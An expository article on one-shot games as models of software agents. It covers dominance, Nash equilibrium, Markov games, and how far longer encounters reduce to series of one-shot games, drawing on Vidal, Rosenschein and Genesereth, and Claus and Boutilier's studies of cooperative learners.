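# One-Shot Games as a Model of Software Agents, and When a Longer Encounter Can Be Treated as a Series of Them

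## What a one-shot game is

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on the choices of others. The people, firms, robots or programs making the choices are called agents, or players. The simplest object in the theory is the one-shot game, which many authors call a single-shot simultaneous-move game. Each agent chooses once, without first seeing any other agent's choice, and a fixed rule determines each agent's payoff from the combination of choices.

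Most of game theory concerns the decisions of rational people. Computer scientists borrowed it for multiagent systems. Shoham and Leyton-Brown's *Multiagent Systems* (2009) loosely defines these as systems of several autonomous entities with diverging information, diverging interests or both. José Vidal's *Learning in Multiagent Systems* (2003) gives two typical encounters between such agents: programs that submit sealed bids to an auction, and two robots on a collision course, each of which must stay on its path or swerve. In both, the right move for one agent depends on what the other does. Vidal also suggests that a series of one-shot games can describe many encounters that run over many moves. Whether it can depends on what the definition of a one-shot game includes and especially on what it leaves out.

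### Agents, strategies and payoffs

The normal form of a game is a list of the following items:

- a finite set of agents, N = {1, 2, …, n};
- for each agent i, a set Sᵢ of strategies;
- for each agent i, a payoff function uᵢ.

A strategy profile s = (s₁, s₂, …, sₙ) contains one strategy for each agent. The set of all profiles is the product S = S₁ × S₂ × … × Sₙ, and the payoff function uᵢ assigns a number uᵢ(s) to every profile in S. Agent i's payoff depends on the whole profile, not just its own strategy, which is the only formal difference between a game and an ordinary decision problem. The usual notation for separating agent i's strategy from everyone else's is s = (sᵢ, s₋ᵢ).

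The number of strategy profiles grows quickly with the number of agents. Two agents with two strategies each have four profiles, while ten such agents have 1,024, and each of those 1,024 needs ten payoffs, one per agent.

An action is a single move at one point of decision. A strategy is a complete plan that names an action for every point at which the agent might have to choose. In a one-shot game each agent has exactly one such point, so the two are the same, and Vidal uses the words interchangeably. They differ once an encounter has more than one move, and much confusion about "reducing" long encounters to short ones comes from treating them as the same. Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *Representations of Games*, point out that an "action" in the normal form may be a whole controller, a program that runs an agent for any length of time. The payoff is then the expected result of running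 all the controllers together. The definition of a one-shot game allows this, so such a game can represent a week of activity.

### Reading a table and solving it

With two agents, a payoff table holds the entire normal form. This is Vidal's example:

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 8, 2 | 9, 4 |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | 1, 2 | 3, 1 |

Agent 1 chooses the row and agent 2 the column. Each cell lists agent 1's payoff first, then agent 2's, so the top right cell means u₁(A, B) = 9 and u₂(A, B) = 4.

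Agent 1 does better with row A whatever agent 2 plays. Row A gives it 8 rather than 1 if agent 2 plays A, and 9 rather than 3 if agent 2 plays B. Agent 1 can therefore choose row A without predicting agent 2's move. Agent 2's best choice depends on agent 1's, because column B gives it more against row A (4 rather than 2) and column A gives it more against row B (2 rather than 1). But agent 2 can work out that agent 1 will not play row B, so it plays B. The solution is (A, B), which happens to give both agents their highest payoff in the table.

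In general, strategy sᵢ strictly dominates strategy sᵢ′ if

uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) > uᵢ(sᵢ′, s₋ᵢ) for every s₋ᵢ.

Iterated dominance deletes every strictly dominated strategy, then repeats this on the smaller table until no dominated strategies are left. Only one cell remains in this game, but in many games, as Vidal concedes, the procedure stops while the table is still large.

Vidal also defines weak dominance, by replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to", and sees no reason for a rational agent to play a weakly dominated strategy either. But on his wording two identical rows dominate each other, so one would have to delete both. Shoham and Leyton-Brown avoid this by also requiring a strict inequality against at least one s₋ᵢ. Even then, a weakly dominated strategy, unlike a strictly dominated one, can be a best reply to some choice by the others.

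### What the numbers mean and who knows them

The payoffs are utilities, not sums of money. Most people would rather have $999,999 for certain than even odds of $2 million or nothing, although the gamble has the higher expected payment. In 1944 von Neumann and Morgenstern showed how to build a scale on which expected values match preferences. The agent's best outcome gets the number 1 and its worst gets 0. The utility u(o) of any outcome o in between is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between having o for certain and a lottery that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. If the agent's preferences satisfy six conditions, among them completeness, transitivity and continuity, such a p always exists, and the agent ranks all lotteries by their expected utility. Game theorists can therefore average payoffs whenever chance enters a game.

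The zero and unit of an agent's utility scale are arbitrary, because multiplying all its payoffs by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, leaves its preferences unchanged. So the 9 and the 4 in Vidal's table do not show that agent 1 does better than agent 2, and their sum has no meaning without a further assumption about how to compare the two scales. A utility should also cover everything the agent cares about, including fairness and altruism, which Poole and Mackworth mention. If the agents are kind to each other, the payoffs should already reflect it, so their kindness is not an objection to the table.

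Agent 2's reasoning in the dominance example also relied on knowledge of agent 1. The standard assumption is that the payoffs are common knowledge, meaning that every agent knows them, every agent knows that every agent knows them, and so on without end. The example needs less than this. Agent 1 has to know only its own payoffs, while agent 2 has to know both agents' payoffs and trust agent 1 not to play a dominated row. Longer chains of deletion require more layers of knowledge about what other agents know. But Vidal points out that in many real multiagent systems an agent knows only its own payoffs, in which case agent 2 could not rule out agent 1's dominated row.

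### Best responses and equilibrium

Dominance settles nothing in the next game. Two drivers approach each other in a country without traffic rules, and each must keep to the left or to the right:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response to s₋ᵢ is a strategy that gives agent i at least as high a payoff as any other strategy when the others play s₋ᵢ. If the other driver drives on the left, the best response is to drive on the left, and likewise for the right. A Nash equilibrium is a strategy profile in which every agent's strategy is a best response to the others', so no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. (Left, Left) and (Right, Right) are both Nash equilibria.

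This is a pure coordination game, since the two agents have the same payoff in every cell and so no conflict of interest. The game is still hard to play, because the payoffs don't favour either equilibrium. Vidal counts this as a weakness of the equilibrium concept, since in a game with several equilibria we do not know which one the agents will reach, if any. He adds that an equilibrium only ensures that no agent can gain by deviating alone, so two agents who change their strategies together may both do better.

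Matching pennies is the opposite case, a game of pure conflict. Each agent shows one side of a coin. Agent 1 wins if the sides match and agent 2 wins if they differ:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

The payoffs in each cell sum to zero, hence the name zero-sum game. Whatever cell one picks, one of the agents would rather have chosen differently, so no pair of definite choices is an equilibrium. What the agents can do is randomise. A mixed strategy σᵢ is a probability distribution over agent i's strategies, and a pure strategy is the special case that puts probability 1 on a single one. The expected payoff of a mixed profile σ weights each pure profile by the chance that it comes up:

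uᵢ(σ) = Σₛ uᵢ(s) · σ₁(s₁) · σ₂(s₂) · … · σₙ(sₙ).

Multiplying the probabilities in this way assumes that the agents randomise independently of one another.

Suppose agent 2 shows heads with probability q. Agent 1 then expects to earn q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 from heads and 1 − 2q from tails. If q is above ½, agent 1 should always show heads, and if q is below ½, it should always show tails, but agent 2 would then want to change its strategy. Agent 1 is indifferent only when q = ½, and the same calculation for agent 2 shows that agent 1 must also show heads with probability ½. The unique equilibrium is therefore for both to toss a fair coin. Nash proved in 1951 that every game with finitely many agents and strategies has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed. The drivers' game has a third equilibrium, in which each driver picks a side by tossing a fair coin. They then meet safely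 half the time, for an expected payoff of ½, which is worse for both than either equilibrium with a fixed side.

A mixed strategy can also dominate an action that no single action dominates. For example, one action might always yield a payoff of 1, while a second yields 3 against left and 0 against right, and a third yields 0 against left and 3 against right. Neither the second nor the third dominates the first, but choosing between them by coin toss does, because it yields 1.5 on average whatever the opponent does.

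A software agent can literally "play" a probability by calling a randomisation subroutine and acting on the result, which is Vidal's reading. Shoham and Leyton-Brown list others. The probabilities may express what the other agents believe about a choice that is in fact definite. They may also be long-run frequencies in repeated play, or the shares of a large population whose members each do one fixed thing. These readings give the same numbers in the formula above, but they are different claims about the agents, and the difference matters when somebody estimates probabilities from a record of past play.

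An agent that does not want to guess at the others' behaviour can ask for a guarantee instead. Its maximin strategy is the one that makes its worst-case payoff as large as possible:

max over σᵢ of min over σ₋ᵢ of uᵢ(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ).

In matching pennies, if agent 1 shows heads with probability p, it earns on average 2p − 1 against heads and 1 − 2p against tails. Each is the negative of the other, so the lower one is never above zero and reaches zero only at p = ½. The cautious strategy is therefore also the equilibrium strategy. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that in every finite zero-sum game between two agents, the most an agent can guarantee itself on average equals its equilibrium payoff. In other games, these payoffs can differ. A driver choosing a side of the road can guarantee at most ½ on average, and only by tossing a coin, which is half of what the driver would get if both drivers agreed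 on a side.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Between pure coordination and pure conflict lies the most famous table in the subject. Each agent can cooperate or defect:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

An agent that defects gets 5 rather than 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the other defects. Defecting therefore strictly dominates cooperating for both agents, so the only equilibrium is for both to defect and get 1 each, although both would get 3 if both cooperated. Economists call an outcome Pareto optimal if no other outcome is better for one agent and at least as good for the others. Mutual defection is the only one of the four outcomes that is not Pareto optimal.

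A payoff table is a prisoner's dilemma if c > a > d > b, where c is the payoff from defecting against a cooperator, a from mutual cooperation, d from mutual defection and b from cooperating against a defector. Some authors also require a to exceed the average of b and c, so that two agents cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other. The payoffs here meet both conditions, since 5 > 3 > 1 > 0 and 3 > 2.5.

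Shoham and Leyton-Brown illustrate the prisoner's dilemma with network software. Two users share a network whose traffic protocol, TCP, makes a sender slow down when the network is congested. Each user can install a correct implementation or a defective one that never slows down. If both install the correct version, each has a delay of 1 millisecond. If both install the defective version, each has a delay of 3 milliseconds. If only one installs the defective version, that user has no delay and the other has a delay of 4 milliseconds. A user who faces this choice once does better with the defective version no matter what the other user installs.

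### "Simultaneous" is about knowledge

The phrase "simultaneous-move" suggests that the agents act at the same instant. They need not. Suppose that in matching pennies agent 1 puts down a coin at nine in the morning and covers it, and agent 2 puts one down at noon without looking. One can draw this as a tree:

```
                      Agent 1
                    /         \
               heads           tails
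                /                 \
        ( Agent 2  . . . . . .  Agent 2 )    <- one information set
          /     \               /     \
      heads    tails        heads    tails
      1, −1    −1, 1        −1, 1    1, −1
```

Agent 2 moves at one of two positions, but cannot tell which. The dotted line joins them into an information set, a group of positions that the agent about to move cannot tell apart. Agent 2 must therefore make the same choice at both, so it has two strategies, heads and tails, as in the table. The tree could also be drawn with agent 2 at the top and agent 1 below, and the table would be the same.

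Removing the dotted line lets agent 2 see how the coin lands. Agent 2 then always shows the opposite side, so agent 1 loses 1 every time instead of breaking even on average. Only agent 2's knowledge has changed. The order of moves, the clock times and the payoffs at the ends of the branches stay the same. In practice, the maximin guarantee means that agent 2 gains nothing from knowing that agent 1 tosses a fair coin, as long as agent 2 does not see how it lands.

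A sealed-bid auction that accepts bids over a whole day is a simultaneous-move game if no bidder learns of another's bid before submitting its own. Two trading programs that act within the same millisecond are not playing a simultaneous-move game if the slower one reads the other's order before placing its own.

### Longer encounters: trees, states and the future

The tree above is a small example of the extensive form, which Vidal calls the extended form. A game in extensive form consists of a tree of positions, a label on each position naming the agent who moves there, a branch for each action open to that agent, a division of each agent's positions into information sets, and a payoff for every agent at each end of the tree. Some positions may belong to chance, with fixed probabilities on their branches. If every information set contains a single position, each agent knows everything that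 has happened so far, and the game has perfect information. The prisoner's dilemma, and any other game in which two agents choose without knowing each other's choice, requires an information set with more than one position.

A strategy in a tree specifies an action for each of the agent's information sets, including those that play may never reach. Shoham and Leyton-Brown illustrate this with a brother and sister who have two identical presents to share. The brother proposes a split (both for himself, one each, or both for her), and she accepts or refuses. If she refuses, neither gets anything. He has three strategies. She has two actions, yes and no, but her strategy must include an answer to each of his three proposals, so she has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 strategies.

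An agent in a game tree can randomise by picking a whole plan at random before play begins or by making a fresh random choice at every information set. Kuhn proved in 1953 that the two methods are equivalent for agents that never forget what they once knew or did. The equivalence can fail for agents that do forget, so it can fail when someone cuts a long game into pieces and gives the agent at each piece no record of the earlier ones.

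A tree keeps the full history of play, and much of that history may be irrelevant. Two robots in a corridor need to know where they are, not how they got there. A state is a summary of the situation that is enough, together with the agents' present actions, to fix the payoffs now and the chances of what comes next. A Markov game, or stochastic game, builds on this idea. It consists of

- a set of agents, each with a set of actions;
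- a finite set of states;
- a payoff rᵢ(x, a) to each agent i when the agents take the joint action a in state x;
- a probability P(x′ | x, a) that the next state is x′.

In each state, the agents choose their actions at the same time, collect their payoffs, and move on to the next state. The one-shot game they play at each step is called the stage game. A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. If there is only one agent, the model is a Markov decision process, the standard model of one decision-maker in a changing environment. It becomes a repeated game if there is only one state, because the agents then play the same stage game at every step.

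There remains the question of how to combine payoffs from different stages. If the encounter has no fixed end, their plain sum may be infinite. The usual remedy is discounting: choose a factor γ between 0 and 1 and give the agent

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where rₜ is its payoff at stage t. One can read γ as impatience. Or one can suppose that the agent cares equally about every stage but that the game stops after each one with probability 1 − γ. The mathematics is the same on both readings. Adding up the stages at all is an assumption, too. It rules out an agent that cares, say, only about its worst stage.

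Take an agent that receives 3 at every stage, with γ = 0.9. Its discounted total is 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30. Of this, 3 comes from the present stage and 27 from everything afterwards. The 27 is the continuation value, the utility an agent can expect from everything after the present stage. In a Markov game it depends on where the present actions lead, so the full consequence for agent i of the joint action a in state x is

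Qᵢ(x, a) = rᵢ(x, a) + γ Σ P(x′ | x, a) Vᵢ(x′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states x′, and Vᵢ(x′) is the discounted total that agent i can expect from x′ onward. The first term is the payoff now and the rest is the continuation value. A lecture from the University of Waterloo (2025) treats these Q-values as the payoffs of a normal-form game that the agents face at each stage. That game is the state game: a stage game whose payoffs include the continuation value.

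Someone who knows the rules of a Markov game can write down the immediate payoffs rᵢ directly. Filling in the Q-values correctly also requires knowing how the agents will play later, because Vᵢ(x′) depends on what they all do from x′ onward. If that later behaviour changes, the present table of Q-values changes too, even though the rules stay the same.

### Vidal's claim

Vidal writes that a single-shot game is a good model for the situations agents often face in a multiagent system "where the encounters mostly require coordination". For longer encounters, he writes that the extended form is best suited to more complex scenarios in which each move puts the agents in a different state, but that many scenarios that seem to need it "can actually be described by a series of single-shot games". He adds that many researchers in the field take this approach.

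One-shot games need not involve coordination. Matching pennies and the prisoner's dilemma are one-shot games just as much as the drivers' game is, and Vidal's own example of the auction is a contest. His claim about coordination must therefore be about which real encounters can be reduced to a single table with little loss. Coordination plausibly fits well because agents that want the same outcome have little reason to threaten, repay or mislead one another, which are the things that need a history. Vidal does not make this argument himself, however, and it is weaker for agents that could use earlier rounds to settle on a convention.

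Vidal says that many longer encounters can be described as a series of one-shot games, but he gives no condition that separates those that can from those that cannot, and he does not convert an example. The closest thing to an example in his article is CLRI, a theory he uses to predict how one agent's learning disturbs the learning of the others. At each time step in that model, the agents face a state drawn from a fixed probability distribution, regardless of what they did before. They act simultaneously, and each receives a payoff. Because their actions cannot change which game comes next, one can split the encounter into one-shot games without losing any continuation value that runs through the state. Only what the agents have learned carries over from one step to the next. This is about the most favourable case for Vidal's claim, since in most encounters that people model as Markov games,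 the agents' actions do affect the state.

For those encounters, the best general support is a theorem in Shoham and Leyton-Brown. It states that every Markov game with finitely many states and actions and discounted payoffs has a Nash equilibrium in which each agent's choice depends only on the current state and the time. The same strategies remain an equilibrium from any starting state, so every such game has at least one equilibrium that fits a series of state games. The theorem does not rule out other equilibria that rely on memory, nor does it imply that actual agents will find the one without it.

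Vidal cautions that solution concepts such as dominance and Nash equilibrium assume agents who are rational, have common knowledge of the payoffs, and are clever enough to repeat the mathematician's reasoning. He writes that these concepts describe what smart, well-informed people would do and are "not necessarily meant to explain the behavior of machine-learning agents". He thinks learning agents are rarely at equilibrium, because they are not sophisticated enough, they lack information, or their designers intended them not to be. A designer who knew the equilibrium strategy in advance could program it in and would not need learning. When several agents learn at once, each one's best behaviour shifts as the others change theirs, which Vidal calls the moving target function problem.

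He gives an example in which the table is correct and the agents still go wrong. Two agents repeatedly play a game that pays them for choosing different actions, A and B. Both use fictitious play, a simple learning rule. Each agent counts how often the other has chosen each action, treats the proportions as probabilities, and plays a best response. Both start with a count of 1 for A and 1.5 for B, so each expects B and plays A. The counts become 2 and 1.5, so each now expects A and plays B. That brings the counts to 2 and 2.5, and the cycle repeats forever. The agents alternate between (A, A) and (B, B) and receive the worst possible payoff every time. Yet each plays A half the time, which is its probability in the game's mixed equilibrium, so an observer who looked only at the frequencies would conclude that the agents had found the equilibrium. Two agents who played the equilibrium by tossing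 independent coins would choose different actions in about half the rounds.

### Three operations under one name

People speak of "reducing" a long encounter to one-shot games when they mean any of three different things:

- **One large table of complete plans.** Each row or column is a strategy for the entire encounter, and the agents choose among these plans once, before anything happens.
- **A chain of small tables that include the future.** Each state has its own table of present actions, whose payoffs are the immediate payoff plus the continuation value.
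- **The same table repeated.** The agents play one stage game again and again with its immediate payoffs, and whatever links the rounds must come from what they remember.

Vidal's "series of single-shot games" could mean the chain or the repetition, and it is unclear from his text which. It cannot mean the large table, which is a single game. Yet the large table has the strongest guarantee, since every finite tree has an equivalent table with the same Nash equilibria. But the table can be very large. By a formula in Poole and Mackworth, an agent that makes one yes-or-no decision after observing n yes-or-no signals has 2 to the power 2ⁿ strategies, which is more than four billion for five signals.

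## Agents that share one table and cannot talk

Vidal recommends one-shot games for encounters that mostly require coordination. We can examine this directly by giving two agents one payoff table and no means of communicating, then working out how much of their behaviour the table determines. Three computer scientists at Stanford used logic to do this in the 1980s. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) used programs that had to learn the payoffs by trial and error. Both studies found that even when the agents want exactly the same thing, the table can leave much of their behaviour undetermined.

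### Rational but not benevolent

Early work on distributed artificial intelligence assumed that all the agents in a system had the same goal, or goals that did not conflict. Rosenschein and Genesereth (1985), in *Deals Among Rational Agents*, named this the benevolent agent assumption and rejected it as unrealistic. For example, two automated secretaries arranging a meeting serve different owners, and autonomous vehicles from two allied armies may have different missions. Even robots building a space station together can conflict over details, for instance when fuel runs low.

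Without benevolence, an agent needs another basis for predicting what the others will do. Genesereth, Ginsberg and Rosenschein (1986) looked for that basis in rationality in *Cooperation Without Communication*, which began as a 1984 Stanford report. They started with basic rationality, which rules out plainly bad moves. In Rosenschein and Genesereth's notation, pay(i, m) is the set of payoffs that agent i might receive from move m, given what it assumes about the others. Move d is irrational if every payoff in pay(i, d) is lower than every payoff in pay(i, c) for some other move c. This rules out d but doesn't establish that c is rational, since a third move may be better still.

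How much the rule excludes depends on what the agent assumes. Suppose agent 1, who chooses the row, assumes nothing about agent 2, who might be random or even malicious:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **B** | 3, 2 | 2, 7 |

Row A pays agent 1 at most 1 and row B pays it at least 2, so agent 1 can discard row A. Few tables are this easy. In the next one the same test fails:

| | A | B |
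|---|---|---|
| **A** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |
| **B** | 3, 5 | 0, 1 |

Row A strictly dominates row B for agent 1 because it gives a higher payoff against either column. But to discard row B on that basis, agent 1 must assume that agent 2's choice does not vary with its own. Row A yields 4 against column A and 2 against column B, while row B yields 3 and 0. If agent 2 somehow answered row A with column B and row B with column A, agent 1 would get 2 from row A and 3 from row B. Dominance arguments assume this independence whenever they compare two rows against the same column, usually without stating it.

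If agent 2 assumes that agent 1 is rational and that their choices are independent, it expects agent 1 to play row A, so it plays column B. Each agent then gets 2, although (B, A) would have given them 3 and 5. As in the prisoner's dilemma, sound reasoning about independent choices leads to an outcome that is worse for both.

One might blame the conflict of interest. But independence also gives too little guidance in a table with no conflict at all:

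| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 7, 7 | 4, 4 |
| **B** | 5, 5 | 6, 6 |

Both agents should obviously play A. Yet neither dominance nor equilibrium rules out (B, B), because an agent that expects the other to play B does better by playing B too, and (B, B) is a Nash equilibrium. Rosenschein and Genesereth complained that game theorists had ruled it out by appealing to common sense. An earlier report by the Stanford group instead assumed informed rationality, under which each agent expects the other to respond rationally to whatever move it makes. Agent 1 then expects 7 from row A and 6 from row B, so it plays A. This assumption gives the right answer, but it is a strange one for agents that cannot see each other's moves.

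Common knowledge of rationality would not be enough under the definition now usual in game theory, although Rosenschein and Genesereth also remark that it would be. An agent can rationally play B because it expects the other agent to play B, while believing that the other agent expects the same of it, and so on at every level.

### One procedure in two machines

Genesereth and colleagues' more radical proposal was to judge the rationality of decision procedures instead of single actions. A decision procedure takes any payoff table and the agent's position in it, and returns an action. This change suits computer science because a designer usually writes a program for many situations and may install it in many machines.

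Suppose both agents in a prisoner's dilemma run the same deterministic procedure. The payoff table is symmetric, so the two programs receive the same input and return the same action. The only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation, worth 3 to each agent, and mutual defection, worth 1. A procedure that cooperates therefore does better than one that defects. The dominance argument for defection compares the two actions while holding the other agent's choice fixed, so it relies on outcomes that these programs can never reach.

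In a table that is not symmetric, the procedure must give an action for each seat. In the earlier table, where independent reasoning led to 2 each, agents whose procedure is to play B in the row seat and A in the column seat earn 3 in one seat and 5 in the other. An agent equally likely to sit in either seat expects 4, the highest average of the four cells.

Whether this is a reason to cooperate depends on who chooses the procedure. A company that installs one program in both machines controls both actions, so it faces an ordinary decision and should choose the program that cooperates. If two companies write their programs separately, each can replace its cooperative program with one that defects and collect 5, even if the two programs were identical to begin with. For separate designers, the argument works only if something else links their choices.

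Sharing a procedure can also do harm. In the drivers' game, two copies of any deterministic program choose the same side and pass safely. But if two robots must take different doors, identical deterministic programs with identical inputs will always fail, because they choose the same door. If each robot instead picks the left door with probability p, using its own random numbers, they choose different doors with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most ½. Rosenschein and Genesereth note that the earlier work could not solve such games, which have several equally good plans. They thought that very little communication would be enough. The agents would identify themselves, and a common rule would give the lowest-numbered action to the agent with the lowest name.

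### What promises add

*Deals Among Rational Agents* lets agents exchange much more than names. Each agent submits a backup move and, at the same time, an offer group, which is the set of joint moves it is willing to accept. If the offer groups share one joint move, that move becomes the deal. If they share several, a fair arbiter picks one. The agents must then carry out their parts of the deal. If the offer groups share none, the agents make their backup moves.

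An agent that would accept some payoff must also accept any joint move that pays it at least as much. Rosenschein and Genesereth prove three useful facts about rational offers:

- An agent can always safely offer the joint move it likes best.
- If the others' offers are fixed in advance, it can leave out anything no better than what it could get without a deal.
- If the others are also rational, it can leave out any joint move that is worse for everybody than some other.

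In the prisoner's dilemma, agent 1 therefore offers the outcome in which it alone defects. It does not offer the outcome in which it alone cooperates, and it can leave out mutual defection. It knows that agent 2 will not agree to be exploited and so will not match its favourite offer. Adding mutual cooperation to its offer group can then only help. Agent 2 reasons in the same way, and they agree to cooperate.

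The method also improves the result for the table that led to 2 each. Agent 1 prefers (A, A), which gives it 4, but agent 2 would get only 1 from that and can expect 2 without a deal. Agent 1 therefore also offers (B, A). This is agent 2's best outcome, so agent 2 offers it anyway, and the agents receive 3 and 5.

The arbiter's power to enforce the deal is essential. If the agents merely announced that they would cooperate and then chose freely, defection would still dominate. Even with binding offers, agents can still bargain over which deal they get. In Rosenschein and Genesereth's version of the game of chicken, the agents can get 3 each, or one can get 5 and the other 2. An agent that expects the other to accept 2 will offer only the outcome that gives it 5. If both do this, there is no deal. For a similar game, in which the agents want to meet but prefer different places, Rosenschein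 and Genesereth suggest a composite offer that both must match exactly. If the offers match, the arbiter chooses between the two places at random, which gives each agent an expected payoff of 1.5.

They extend the method to a known series of n games by combining them into one large game. A move in the large game is a list of moves, one for each smaller game. Its payoff might be the sum of the smaller games' payoffs, although they concede that utility theory does not justify adding them. These lists are simpler than strategies for the whole series. In two rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, each player has four possible lists but 2⁵ = 32 full strategies, because a full strategy specifies a first action and then a second action for each of the four possible first-round results. The lists leave out all threats and rewards for good behaviour. This matters little if a binding deal has already fixed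 what everyone will do, but it would be a serious loss for agents who have to enforce their own agreements.

### Same interests, poor results

Claus and Boutilier also studied benevolent agents. Their agents always receive the same payoff as each other, but they do not know the table at the start and have to discover it by playing the stage game repeatedly. The climbing game and the penalty game made the study well known. Each cell in these games' tables needs only one number because both agents receive the same amount.

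The climbing game:

| | Agent 2 plays a | Agent 2 plays b | Agent 2 plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays a** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays b** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Agent 1 plays c** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The penalty game, where k is zero or negative:

| | Agent 2 plays a | Agent 2 plays b | Agent 2 plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays a** | 10 | 0 | k |
| **Agent 1 plays b** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
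| **Agent 1 plays c** | k | 0 | 10 |

The climbing game has one best outcome, (a, a), and a second equilibrium at (b, b). The penalty game has two best outcomes, (a, a) and (c, c). If one agent plays a and the other plays c, they receive the penalty k. That game also has an equilibrium at (b, b), where the payoff is only 2, but neither agent risks a penalty by playing b.

Even if the agents knew the table, they could still miss the best payoff in the climbing game. Suppose agent 1 thinks that agent 2 will play a with probability p and b otherwise. It then expects 41p − 30 from a, 7 − 37p from b and 0 from c. Playing a is best only if p is above 30/41, or about 73%. If p is between about 19% and 73%, agent 1 should play c, which belongs to neither of the two equilibria above. So an agent that cares only about the common payoff can still have good reason to avoid the action that leads to the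 highest one.

Learning makes this worse, because learners begin by trying actions at random. In *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012) calculated that when agent 2 chooses its three actions equally often, agent 1 earns an average of −6.33 from a, −5.67 from b and 1.67 from c. Action a therefore appears to be the worst of the three, even though the best outcome requires it.

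Claus and Boutilier compared two kinds of learner. An independent learner ignores the other agent. It keeps an estimate Q(a) for each of its own actions and, after receiving payoff r, updates the estimate for the action it took:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + λ(r − Q(a)),

where the learning rate λ is a number between 0 and 1. A joint-action learner sees what the other agent did and keeps an estimate for every cell of the table. It also predicts the other's choice as in fictitious play, and from that prediction it calculates an expected payoff for each action of its own. Both kinds choose action a with a probability proportional to e^(Q(a)/T), with the joint-action learner using its expected payoffs in place of Q(a). When the temperature T is high, the choice is nearly random. As T falls, the agent increasingly picks the action with the highest estimate.

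In a simple two-action game that gave a reward of 10 for matching actions and 0 otherwise, independent learners and joint-action learners both learned to coordinate quickly. The independent learners reached each of the two equilibria in about half of 100 trials. The joint-action learners did only slightly better, even though they have much more information, because they average their detailed estimates into one number per action before they choose, and that number is close to what an independent learner learns.

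The climbing game took longer. The learners first gradually moved to (c, c), which is safe but not an equilibrium. Agent 1 then found that b yielded 6 against c, and after a while agent 2 also moved to b, for a payoff of 7, and they stayed at (b, b). An agent that tries a alone from there gets −30, and both would have to try a at the same time to discover the payoff of 11.

Claus and Boutilier showed that both kinds of learner reach an equilibrium with probability approaching 1 if the learning rate shrinks in the right way, the agents keep trying every action, and their random experiments become rarer over time. The equilibrium may not be the best one. Convergence may also take a very long time, because the decline in experimentation that lets the agents settle makes them slow to leave a bad habit.

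Later studies give a better idea of how often plain learners succeed. In *Can Good Learners Always Compensate for Poor Learners?*, Sullivan, Panait and colleagues (2005) tested independent learners in runs of 7,500 rounds. The learners found the best outcome of the climbing game in an average of 463 of 1,000 runs, and one of the two best outcomes of the penalty game with k = −10 in nearly every run. Matignon and colleagues, using different settings, reported a success rate of only 16% in the climbing game.

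For the penalty game with k = −100, the original study and the later one seem to disagree. Claus and Boutilier wrote that such a penalty virtually assures convergence to the poor equilibrium, whereas Matignon and colleagues report success in up to 97% of runs. The explanation is probably the rate at which the agents stop experimenting. Matignon and colleagues started the temperature at 5,000, multiplied it by a fixed factor after each of 3,000 rounds, and ran 1,000 trials for each factor:

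| Factor per round | Trials that reached a best outcome |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0% |
| 0.99 | 61.7% |
| 0.995 | 84% |
| 0.997 | 96.6% |
| 0.998 | 73.4% |

With a factor of 0.9, the temperature falls below 1 after about 80 rounds, before the agents have learned much. With a factor of 0.998, it is still about 12 at the end, above the best payoff in the table, so the agents' choices remain quite random. The payoff table is the same in every row, so a prediction based on it alone would omit the factor that mattered most.

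### Optimism, and partners who do not share it

An agent whose bad results come mainly from its partner's random experiments can try ignoring some of those results. Claus and Boutilier tested this with joint-action learners in the penalty game, with k = −10. Purely optimistic learners, which rated each action by the best payoff it could lead to, did poorly because a and c both looked excellent and the agents could not coordinate on one. Learners that weighted the optimistic value by the chance that the partner would play the matching action reached a best outcome every time. So did learners that used an equal mixture of the optimistic value and the ordinary expected payoff, and these also lost less while learning. The experiments were preliminary, but they started a long line of work on optimistic learners.

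Optimism becomes risky when payoffs are random. In one version of the climbing game, (b, b) gives either 14 or 0 with equal probability. Its average is still 7, but an agent that remembers only the good results will prefer it to an outcome that always gives 11. Matignon and colleagues tested a fully optimistic method that succeeded in every trial of the ordinary climbing game but in only 7% of trials of the random version.

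Sullivan and colleagues asked what happens when the two agents use different methods. Their "lenient" learner ignores many low payoffs early on and fewer later. Another method, FMQ, favours actions that have often produced their highest payoff so far. The numbers below are average successes per 1,000 runs:

| Pair of learners | Climbing game | Version with random payoff at (b, b) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain and plain | 462.7 | 468.5 |
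| Lenient and lenient | 991.6 | 998.0 |
| FMQ and plain | 999.8 | 998.4 |
| Lenient and plain | 468.9 | 0.8 |

Two lenient learners almost always succeed in the random version, and two plain learners succeed nearly half the time, but a mixed pair almost never does. The plain learner settles on c early, and the lenient one eventually has to follow. FMQ helps a plain partner succeed in both games here. But in a harder version, where every cell has a random payoff, a plain learner does worse with FMQ than with another plain learner. So rating how well a learning method coordinates requires specifying its partner.

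More agents bring more noise, because each one sometimes experiments. If each agent experiments with probability ε in a given round, the chance that at least one of n agents does so is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.1, this is 19% with two agents and 41% with five. Matignon and colleagues built a penalty game for larger groups in which the best outcome gave a reward of 10 and a safer one gave 12 or 6 at random. Plain learners found the best outcome in all trials with two agents and in 98% with three, but in only 6% with four and 10% with five.

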